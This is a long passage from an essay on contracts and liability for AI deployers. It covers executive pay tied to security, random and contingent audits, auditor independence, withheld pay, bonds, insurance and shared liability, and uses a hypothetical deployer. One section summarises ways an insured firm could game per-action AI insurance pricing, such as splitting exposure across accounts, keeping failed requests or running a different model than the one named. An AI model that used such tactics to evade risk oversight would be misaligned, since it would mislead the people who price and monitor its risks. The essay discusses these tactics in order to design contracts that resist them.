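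A score of zero would therefore have cost Nadella about 11% of the bonus, whereas failing a gate would have cost him all of it. His stock award was far larger, with a target of $50 million, and depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against other companies'. Growth in Azure and other cloud services, including AI services that customers pay for by use, made up 35% of the revenue measures. At target, cloud growth was worth $17.5 million to him and security was worth $750,000. In the two-task model, a γ this small relative to β would do little to protect safety effort.

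The board's published reasons for the 140% mostly describe activity, such as assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, making progress on six lines of work, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. They don't include a count of breaches. A count would be a poor measure on its own, because breaches depend partly on luck and a careless company may not notice them. But a list of projects shows even less about whether an attacker would find it harder to get in.

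Microsoft later gave every employee a "Security Core Priority" in their performance review (Computer Weekly, *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*). Nadella's cash bonus rose again in the latest year, to $10.3 million (Rediff, *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*), while his total pay fell by about $6 million, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) links the fall to weaker revenue at Xbox. A perfect security score in 2025 would have been worth only $1.5 million to Nadella.

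In November 2026, Microsoft's Azure division announced bigger stock awards for its strongest performers and tougher reviews for the rest, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. If managers judge performance mainly by growth, security will count for relatively less, even though it remains in every employee's review.

It is unclear whether the pay change made Microsoft more secure, because the company changed its engineering and training at about the same time, and there is no similar company that kept the old pay structure to compare it with. Microsoft's case does show that a large firm can quickly add security to its pay contracts, and that the amount tied to security can be small compared with the pay for growth.

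### Random inspection

A retailer that can't measure safety every month can check it occasionally and withhold the fee if Pellworth skipped the work. Let F be the fee at stake, q the chance of an inspection, and S what the deployer saves by skipping. A deployer that does the work keeps F − S. One that skips it keeps F unless an inspector comes, so it expects (1 − q)F. It complies if

F − S ≥ (1 − q)F

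which simplifies to

qF ≥ S

To deter a deployer from skipping safety tests, the chance of inspection times the pay the deployer would forfeit must be at least what it saves by skipping them. Suppose a large deployer saves $200,000 a quarter by skipping its tests, and the client inspects 10% of quarters. The deployer must have at least $2 million at stake. If the most it can forfeit is its quarterly fee of $1 million, the client must inspect at least 20% of quarters.

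The contract also has to let the client take the whole fee after a failed inspection. If a failure costs the deployer at most 10% of a $1 million fee, it risks only $100,000 and would still gain by skipping the work even if it were inspected every quarter. If the deployer would lose the whole fee and the client would also end a contract worth another $1.2 million in future profit, the deployer risks $2.2 million, and inspecting about 9% of quarters is enough to deter skipping. An inspector who notices skipped work only half the time would have to inspect twice as often.

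Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a fuller version. The agent decides how hard to work and, separately, whether to take a costly safety step. An inspection reveals whether it took the step but nothing about its other effort. If it skipped, harm may also follow with probability a, and the agent then gets no pay. If its other effort stays the same, it complies when

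F − S ≥ (1 − q)(1 − a)F

In the example with the $1 million fee, a 6% chance of visible harm each quarter would lower the inspection rate needed from 20% to about 15%. If harm is very rare, a is close to zero and the simpler condition applies.

In Fallah and Jordan's model, the fee is a share of the value that the agent produces. They prove that if harm is rare enough, the agent will not take the safety step without inspections, even if it receives all of that value. If a deployer's work is worth at most $3 million a quarter and skipping the safety step saves $200,000, pay alone can't work unless skipping causes visible harm in at least 6.7% of quarters. Most deployers run a far lower risk of catastrophe, so a contract that relies on stopping pay after a disaster will not make them careful.

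Pay and inspection can partly replace each other. When inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the agent more, so that the agent has more to lose. When the safety step becomes more expensive, pay also rises, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall.

This seems to contradict the two-task model, in which higher pay for output reduces safety effort. But in Fallah and Jordan's model, an inspector always discovers a skipped step and the agent then loses everything, so higher volume pay gives the agent more to lose. If the inspector could see only the paperwork, the deployer would have a strong incentive to do the paperwork and skip the rest.

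A client or laboratory with many deployers has too few inspectors to treat them all alike. In a case study by Fallah and Jordan, agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The principal, here the client or laboratory, may inspect the cheap ones and leave a large fraction of the expensive ones uninspected. It then has to pay the uninspected agents more to keep them safe, so an agent can gain by being expensive to inspect. A deployer might keep its logs in five formats, or cite its clients' confidentiality when asked for them. A contract can reduce this problem by specifying the log format in advance and charging the deployer for difficult inspections.

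Inspections also have to be unpredictable, like the back-checks in Gujarat. For AI, an inspector could ask without warning for the transcripts from a past week that the deployer did not choose, along with the reviewers' notes and the times they opened each file. Those times would expose a reviewer who claimed to have read 200 conversations but opened them all within ten minutes, though firms could learn to evade this check by leaving files open longer.

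### Audits after a good month

The inspections discussed so far are random. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes auditing the hard-to-see task only after the agent does well on the visible one. Effort on each task then makes effort on the other more worthwhile, so the principal can still offer strong incentives for volume.

For example, the retailer could audit Pellworth's transcripts after any month in which the assistant settles more than 70,000 conversations, and pay a $10,000 bonus if the audit shows careful review. If extra effort to raise volume increases the chance of such a month from 40% to 60%, that effort earns Pellworth another $1,000 on average when it has a 50% chance of passing an audit, and $1,800 when it has a 90% chance. Careful review is also worth more when a busy month is more likely. Raising the chance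 of passing from 50% to 90% earns Pellworth another $1,600 on average if the chance of an audit is 40%, and $2,400 if it is 60%.

The audit has to benefit a careful firm. If Pellworth could only lose money in an audit, it would do better to stop at 69,900 conversations to avoid it. A firm with lax review might do that anyway, or move the last week's conversations into the next month. The scheme also leaves quiet months unaudited, and a thief needs very little traffic to write attack software. A retailer could address both problems by keeping a small chance of an audit in every month.

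*How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* shows that the scheme is best only if the signals about the two tasks can be treated separately and the agent is prudent enough, in the economist's sense of guarding strongly against an uncertain income. Nobody knows whether AI deployers are prudent enough in this sense.

Pellworth may also answer to two principals, if the laboratory pays it a commission to encourage usage while the retailer worries about bad answers. *Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001) argues that contingent audits can help with this conflict as well, provided the agent becomes less averse to risk quickly enough as it gets richer. His later paper, *Principles versus principal*, applies the idea to a chief executive whose shareholders want revenue while an outside group wants less pollution. These results are theoretical, but they suggest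 that a laboratory that gives its partners a bonus for high sales could make an audit of their safety work part of the same bonus.

### Separate people with separate pay

All these schemes leave volume and safety with the same firm and try to balance its incentives. An alternative is to split the work between firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if one worker uses a machine and another maintains it, paying the first a piece rate doesn't lead to neglected maintenance. Similarly, one teacher could teach basic skills for test-based pay while another taught higher-level thinking.

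In the two-task model, using separate teams for volume and safety removes the term kvs, because one team's work no longer tires or distracts the other. Suppose a sales and engineering team earns the full value of volume, and a safety team gets flat pay and has the same pride in its work as before (m = 0.6). Volume effort is 1, safety effort is 0.6, and the total surplus is 1.28, compared with 0.81 under the best contract for a single team without a safety measure. At $10,000 a unit, the two firms could spend up to about $4,700 a month on the extra cost of running two teams and still be better off than with one. They would not need to measure safety, though safety effort would still be too low.

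Separation works only if the safety team can stop a deployment and the client can see when it did so and who overruled it. A record of stops and overrides is much easier to check than the quality of the team's reviews. Managers can still weaken the team by giving it a new version on Friday for release on Monday, cutting its budget, calling a new product an update so that it needs no approval, or promoting the people who rarely object. Using an outside safety firm avoids the promotion problem, but that firm also has a reason not to object, because it wants its contract renewed.

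Pay can compromise a safety team even if none of it depends on usage. Laboratories commonly pay staff partly in shares. If an evaluator holds $2 million of shares and cancelling a release would lower their value by 5%, a warning that leads to cancellation costs her $100,000. Paying risk evaluators entirely in cash would remove this conflict of interest. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer at a small deployer who holds shares whose value depends on keeping one big client.

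People who defend paying evaluators in shares reply that a warning is more convincing when giving it costs the evaluator money. They add that colleagues may be more willing to accept a painful decision from someone who shares their fortunes than from someone they see as an outsider. This might be true in a company with no fixed rules for responding to a bad test result. But under a good procedure, the company would estimate the risk and then take an action agreed in advance, so the evaluator's apparent loyalty wouldn't matter. The defenders' argument also covers only the warnings that evaluators give, while the conflict of interest does harm earlier, when an evaluator with a doubtful result decides that it probably isn't serious.

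Cost is a weaker objection to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, because few employees evaluate risk. If 30 evaluators each received $500,000 a year in shares, replacing those shares with cash would cost $15 million a year, whereas replacing everyone's could cost a laboratory hundreds of millions. Deciding whom to include is harder, because executives and directors make the final decision and ordinary researchers are often the first to notice a problem. If only the official evaluators get cash, the people who can overrule them still gain from the release. Researchers may also be reluctant to become evaluators if it means giving up shares in a fast-growing company.

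Another idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, then award a large prize. This would exclude people who need a salary and leave the rest looking for income from others who may want a particular answer. It would also fail to reward the most useful warnings, which lead a company to prevent the harm.

### Credits and staff time for safety alone

A lab could give its deployers tokens that they may use only for testing, or pay for some hours of review. This is easy to administer because the lab already meters tokens, and it doesn't put the deployers' income at risk.

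Deployers rarely lack tokens, though. Pellworth's 500 scripted test conversations cost $50, at ten cents each. Reading them carefully takes 25 hours, at three minutes each, and costs $1,000 at $40 an hour. Free tokens would cover about 5% of the total cost. They would matter more for a tester that runs a model thousands of times on long, expensive tasks.

Paying for staff meets the need more directly, but the money is easier to divert. Pellworth's two reviewers together work 320 hours a month and cost $12,800. If the laboratory gives the firm $6,400 a month for review, Pellworth can charge one reviewer's wages to the grant and spend the money it saves on new features. Its receipts would be accurate, but the firm would do no more review than before. A grant that pays half the wage of a third reviewer is harder to divert because Pellworth receives the money only if it hires one, though it might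 still ask her to help with a launch when it is busy.

Diverted tokens are also hard to recognise. A firm can describe ordinary product testing as safety testing, or run the same easy script repeatedly to use up its credits before they expire. The laboratory would see the usage but would have to read the tests to judge their quality. It could instead lend the deployer one of its own employees, who would answer to the laboratory and could report what the tests found.

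Microsoft's proxy statement lists the equivalent of 34,000 engineers, the largest published example of staff time set aside for security. Such a figure normally adds up parts of many people's time, so its accuracy depends on how managers classify the work. Computer Weekly reports that 50,000 employees have taken part in the company's security training. Attendance is easy to count but only loosely related to what people do afterwards.

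### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gates, multipliers and inspections all need somebody to judge the work, and that person's pay can bias the judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information verify laboratories' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and uses models internally, because testing one model can miss risks that come from the organisation around it.

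Their first rule on money is that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result. They consider this insufficient, since an auditor may still expect a harsh report to cost it future work or access. Brundage and colleagues therefore add several safeguards:

- lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and other members of the team disclose theirs;
- audit firms keep consulting work strictly apart from auditing;
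- people moving between auditors and laboratories wait for a period before working on the other side;
- standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor;
- no single client provides a large part of an audit firm's revenue.

Other professions often limit the share of an auditor's yearly fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in frontier AI because there are few companies to audit. An auditor with six equal clients gets about 17% of its income from each, so it would need at least seven to stay under 15%. It could also take on clients outside frontier AI or other kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI, so a long waiting period for former laboratory employees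 could leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest letting recent laboratory employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions instead of leading an audit.

The paper also lists alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, the businesses that use the models, or an industry body that collects a levy. The paper doesn't recommend any of these yet because evidence on how well they work is limited, but it calls for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026.

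A levy could be small. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised about $16 million from Anthropic alone for the first half of 2026, enough for some 80 evaluations at $200,000 each. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for a central fund, though it tested the fund only along with other changes. If laboratories still picked their own auditors, the auditors would still have an incentive to please them, even if the fund paid.

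For deployers, the laboratory could run such a fund itself. It could keep 1% of its partners' commissions, assign an auditor to each partner at random and pay every auditor the same fee. This would stop Pellworth from choosing a lenient auditor. But the laboratory also earns money when Pellworth sells more, so it might be slow to act on a bad report about a partner with high sales. Sending the report to the client as well would make it harder to ignore.

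Under the European Union's template for laws on product certification by outside bodies, Decision No 768/2008/EC, the pay of a certifying body's top managers and assessors must not depend on the number of assessments carried out or on their results. This rule is binding only where a particular law adopts it.

The rule would prevent an AI testing firm from paying its staff a bonus for each completed evaluation or each client that passes. But it covers only individual pay, not the firm's income. The firm can still earn a fee for every evaluation from clients that are free to hire another tester next year, and its managers know this even if their salaries are fixed.

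## Making deployers pay for later harm: withheld pay, bonds, liability and insurance

Even a good auditor can't tell how closely a reviewer read a set of transcripts, but a serious accident is usually easier to see. If careless deployers have more accidents than careful ones, a client can tie the deployer's pay to whether accidents happen later, instead of trying to monitor the work.

### Withheld pay and clawbacks

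Suppose Pellworth can save S a month by skimping on review, and that this raises the monthly chance of a serious incident from a₁ to a₀. If an incident costs the firm W in lost pay, it gains nothing by skimping as long as

(a₀ − a₁)W ≥ S

The condition has the same form as the one for random inspections, except that the added chance of an accident replaces the chance of an inspection.

Pellworth has an incident in one month out of 50 if it is careless and one out of 200 if it is careful, so carelessness raises the monthly risk by 1.5 percentage points. If skimming transcripts saves the firm $1,500 a month, it needs to have $100,000 at stake to offset that saving. The retailer could withhold 10% of the $28,000 monthly fee and release each payment three years later if there has been no incident. After three years, the balance would be $100,800. With a one-year wait, it would be only $33,600,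 enough to offset savings of about $500 a month.

But accidents are only a rough measure of how careful a firm is. Over three years, Pellworth has about a one in six chance of losing the withheld balance through bad luck if it is careful, and about a one in two chance of losing it if it is careless. The retailer would have to pay Pellworth more to accept that risk, and also to wait for the money. If Pellworth borrows at 15% a year, $2,800 due in three years is worth about $1,840 to it today.

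The retailer could instead use a clawback, paying the whole fee at once and demanding part of it back after an incident. Pellworth would not have to wait for its money, but it may have spent that money on wages or gone out of business by the time the harm comes to light.

Both methods became common in banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Their spread doesn't show that they made banks safer, because regulators also raised capital requirements and tightened supervision in those years. More informative evidence comes from loan-officer experiments by Cole and colleagues, in which delay weakened the effect of penalties. This suggests that a client that waits longer may motivate the deployer less, even though it will catch more of the harm.

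Waiting is also no use if nobody notices the harm, as with many of the suspect accounts at Wells Fargo.

### The judgment-proof problem

A court can make a deployer pay for harm even if its contract doesn't require it to, but only up to what the deployer owns. A party that can't pay in full for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

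Take a deployer larger than Pellworth, with $10 million in assets. One of its projects has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a $500,000 precaution would remove that risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But the deployer can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 and it doesn't buy the precaution. Tsoy's result that growing firms buy more safety depends on ruling out cases like this, where the harm can exceed the firm's assets.

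The same deployer will also accept work it should refuse. If a project earns $400,000 and carries the same 1% risk, its expected harm far exceeds its profit, but the deployer still expects to net $300,000.

The legal rule affects how much a firm must have to lose before a precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a different precaution costs $300,000 and halves the 1% risk. Under strict liability, a firm that buys it still has a 0.5% chance of losing everything, so the precaution is worth buying only if the firm has at least $60 million in assets. Under negligence, a firm that buys it and is therefore judged careful owes nothing even if the accident happens, so $30 million is enough. Shavell proves the general result. However, a negligence rule requires the court to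 work out after an accident how careful the firm was. That brings back the problem of unseen effort, though a court needs to examine only the few firms that have accidents.

A forfeitable bond has the same limit. The deployer would need to have $50 million at stake for the $500,000 precaution to be worthwhile, because 1% of $50 million is $500,000. The deployer has only $10 million, so someone else would have to guarantee the other $40 million.

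If the guarantor can check whether the precaution is in place, it will charge $400,000 more when the precaution is missing. Together with the $100,000 the deployer itself expects to lose, this is just enough to make the precaution worth buying. A guarantor that can't check has to charge the same price either way, so the deployer again has only $100,000 to gain from care.

### What insurers can see

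Insurance works in much the same way. A policy covering the full $100 million would cost at least $1 million if the firm skipped the precaution, and nine-tenths of that would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that a judgment-proof firm will buy such a policy only if it dislikes risk and has enough assets to protect.

A law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can observe whether the deployer takes the precaution, the deployer will spend $500,000 on it to avoid a $1 million premium. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may be worse than none. For example, if the precaution cost only $60,000, an uninsured deployer would buy it to protect its own $10 million, but a fully insured one would save nothing by buying it.

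Shavell expects insurers to find equipment easier to verify than behaviour. His example is an insurer that can't tell how well an electric utility trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer could easily confirm that Pellworth had installed software to detect stolen keys, but would struggle to confirm that its reviewers read carefully. A discount for the software alone could draw attention away from review, for the same reason that volume pay does.

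### When the laboratory has to pay

A company facing large liabilities might deliberately hire a contractor that couldn't pay damages. *Liability and organizational choice* argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, which can create more liability. The extra cost may exceed what the company saves by contracting out.

Another way to discourage the strategy is to make the laboratory pay for any harm its deployer can't. In the example, the laboratory would then bear up to $90 million of the harm, an expected loss of $900,000. The deployer already has a $100,000 incentive to take the precaution and needs at least $400,000 more. If the laboratory could check that the precaution was in place, any payment between $400,000 and $900,000 would leave both firms better off.

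If the laboratory can't check whether the deployer took the precaution, it could offer a bonus for finishing the project without an accident. But the precaution raises the deployer's chance of earning the bonus by only one percentage point, so the bonus would have to be $40 million to make the precaution worthwhile. No laboratory would pay that much to avoid an expected loss of $900,000. It would do better to inspect the deployer, do the safety work itself or refuse to supply the project. Liability would still change the laboratory's behaviour, but mainly by giving it a reason to find out what its deployers do.

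Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, examine when making the principal liable for accidents improves its contract with a firm that has no cash. In their model, a regulator rewards the firm for avoiding accidents and fines it for having them, but can't see what the principal pays it. Because the firm has no cash to lose, it takes care only if it earns a profit when there is no accident. A principal with most of the bargaining power wants to keep that profit, so it pays the firm less when there is no accident than when there is one. This cancels part of the regulator's reward, and the firm takes less care.

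Larger fines can correct this. The firm can't pay them, so the principal does, which gives it a reason to offer the firm better terms. If the principal is rich enough, the firm takes as much care as it would if the regulator could write the contract itself. A poorer principal can't pay large enough fines, so the firm takes less care than that.

The result changes if the firm has most of the bargaining power. The principal then only breaks even, so it recovers the cost of a large fine by paying the firm less when there is no accident. This makes avoiding accidents less rewarding, so the firm takes less care than it would under a smaller fine. Pitchford raised this objection in 1995 to making banks liable for accidents at the firms they lend to. Hiriart and Martimort also find that making the principal pay adds nothing if the regulator can already control the contract.

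A laboratory that offers the same partner terms to thousands of small firms probably has the wealth and bargaining power that the favourable result requires, and regulators rarely see its commission contracts. The case for applying that result is weaker if the deployer is a global consultancy that can negotiate its own terms, and weaker still if the laboratory might go bankrupt. Tirole analyses how extending liability to guarantors who may be unable to pay can spread the damage.

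### Who should pay for a model's mistakes

Liability also affects how reliable laboratories make their models. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor considering surgery, who asks an AI whether a risky step is safe. The AI's answer is either correct because it rests on sound information, or no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the answer, though the check sometimes misses a bad answer. The developer can make the AI more reliable, but buyers can't see whether it has.

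If the expert is liable for harm to others, she checks the answer whenever the check is worth its cost. The developer, however, spends nothing on reliability. It doesn't pay for accidents, and it can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does improve the AI, but the expert may check too little because someone else will pay for her mistakes. (She may also check too much, if her reputation is at stake and shifting the liability makes her willing to use a model that she would otherwise have avoided.)

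Making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking, which requires an AI of middling quality. Nobody uses a very poor AI, and nobody needs to check a very good one. With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative numbers, expert liability is better under their formulas when between about 14% and 65% of the AI's answers rest on sound information. At 65%, the AI is right about 83% of the time, because its other answers are coin tosses and half of those are right. Above that level, the expert and the developer together do better if the developer is liable. The best rule may therefore change as models improve.

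A third rule would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked the answer. Experts would then check too often, sometimes only to pass on the liability. Even so, with this rule available, making the expert liable would be best in fewer cases. The expert would also have to prove that she checked, and Pellworth could more easily prove that a reviewer opened a transcript than that she read it.

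If buyers could see how reliable the AI was, making the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives. This is an argument for combining deployers' liability with independent tests of the laboratory's model. But De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay, and they cite earlier work by Hay and Spier which suggests that manufacturers should sometimes cover damages that users can't.

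### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe among laboratories

Some harms would be too large for even a laboratory to pay for. Friedman's Lawfare article *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if a laboratory causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other laboratories should cover the rest. American states have similar arrangements for insurance companies that fail. Each laboratory's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

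Hurricane Katrina, one of Friedman's comparisons, caused an estimated $125 billion in damage. If a laboratory did that much harm and could pay only $25 billion, the others would owe the remaining $100 billion, and one with a 20% share would owe $20 billion. The laboratories would have a strong reason to watch each other and share safety tools, since any rival's accident could cost them money.

A laboratory may take more risks if its rivals will help pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible laboratory has paid all it can. He grants that this could destroy a laboratory that was close to an important safety advance, and suggests that the rivals could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan.

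The proposal does not cover deployers directly, but it would affect them if courts held laboratories liable for what deployers did with their models. Each laboratory would then have a stake in how its rivals ran their partner programmes. Friedman notes that the proposal would have little effect if courts rarely found the responsible firm liable.

### Bonds and insurance designed for AI

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines a bond with a limit on liability. People affected by an AI system contribute money for or against letting it run, and the rule for adding up contributions favours broad support over a few large sums. If the supporters win by enough, the deployer gets a licence for a fixed amount of computing power. The deployer loses its bond if a later review finds that the system did harm. Its liability is capped at the bond as long as it stays within the licence,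 and is unlimited otherwise.

The cap gives deployers a reason to join, but it can weaken their incentive to take care. With a $2 million bond, the deployer in the earlier example would expect to lose only $20,000 from the 1% risk, compared with $100,000 under ordinary liability. The bond also compensates only victims who contributed against the system, so a shopper who never heard of the vote would get nothing.

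Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, and they also consider it unsuitable for harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is open to dispute. Chips could certify which model ran and how much computing power it used, but people would still have to judge whether the model had done harm.

An insurer could instead charge for risks as the AI takes them. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts with a policy that puts a price on each action with consequences, such as issuing a refund. The insured firm might try to reduce the charge in five ways:

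- splitting a large action into several small ones;
- choosing the safe fallback action after seeing the price;
- spreading the risk over related companies or accounts;
- using a model whose requests often fail before the insurer can price them;
- naming a reliable model in the policy and running a worse one.

A firm can lower its total charge by splitting its exposure across several accounts if the charge rises faster than the exposure. Suppose the charge in dollars is the square of the exposure in thousands of dollars. An exposure of $100,000 then costs $10,000 on a single account but only $1,000 if the firm divides it equally among ten. To prevent this, Chen proposes adding up the exposure across all the accounts that one firm controls and charging for the total.

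Failed requests look safe because nothing happens. In one set of Chen's tests, about 36% of the requests from Kimi K2.5 were invalid. Suppose the average charge is $5, a successful action is worth $3 to the firm and a failure costs it $1. The firm then loses $2 when an action succeeds but only $1 when a request fails, so it is $1 better off with the failure. Chen would remove this gain by sending each failure to a person and charging the firm a fee at least as large as the average charge. Penalties for naming the wrong model would similarly make it in the firm's interest to name the right one.

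Neither design has been tested as a working contract. Chen checks the result on failed requests against recorded test runs and warns that a policy can be hard to cheat and still allow unsafe behaviour.

These papers don't show whether AI insurers now charge careful deployers less. In October 2025, Friedman still described commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as something that might become available. A client that relies on a deployer's insurance should ask what the insurer checks and whether the results affect the premium. For example, an insurer could plant errors in Pellworth's transcripts and lower the premium if the reviewers caught most of them. Asking only whether the firm has reviewers would do little to encourage careful reading.

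### Harm that nobody traces or reports

A $50 million bond is large enough in the example only if the deployer loses it after every accident. If victims can trace only one accident in ten to the deployer, the bond has to be $500 million. For attacks made with a stolen key, the retailer could partly avoid this problem by tying the penalty to the theft of the key, which leaves evidence in Pellworth's own systems.

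Penalties also give deployers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose an incident would cost Pellworth $100,000 in withheld pay, and the retailer would discover a hidden one 30% of the time. Hiding the incident would then cost the firm $30,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for reporting it. Hiding incidents also delays repairs and leaves other deployers exposed to the same fault. An engineer at Pellworth whose bonus depends on the withheld money has a similar reason not to tell her manager about an incident.

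The retailer could lower the penalty for incidents that Pellworth reports itself. If Pellworth loses only $25,000 when it reports promptly, reporting costs it less than hiding the incident, which carries an expected loss of $30,000. This barely weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, because the expected loss for a firm that had planned to hide them falls by only $5,000. To keep the full $100,000 penalty for reported incidents, the retailer would have to charge more than $333,000 when it discovers a hidden one, and Pellworth may not have that much. The retailer could set a smaller penalty for hidden incidents if it found more of them, for instance by sampling the logs.

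The credit should only reduce the penalty for a real incident, because paying for each report would encourage pointless ones, as Transocean's card quota did. Reports of near misses could carry no penalty, since they warn the retailer about a danger before anyone is hurt.

### Small firms and very large harms

Requiring deployers to hold enough money to pay for a disaster would shut out many small firms. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some firms that could pay the expected cost and would take reasonable care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can also keep out firms with few assets.

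A guarantee from the laboratory would let some of these firms stay in business. Clients can also reduce the harm a small deployer could cause. The $200 limit on each of Pellworth's refunds does this, and a daily limit on the number of refunds would reduce what a thief could steal before somebody noticed.

No bond could cover the worst catastrophes. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For harm that exceeds a firm's assets, Shavell considers direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. A safety rule can bind a poor firm as well as a rich one, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require. The rule also doesn't make the firm pay for the remaining danger, so the firm may still take on too many risky projects. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money to lose, though criminal penalties are costly for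 society to impose.
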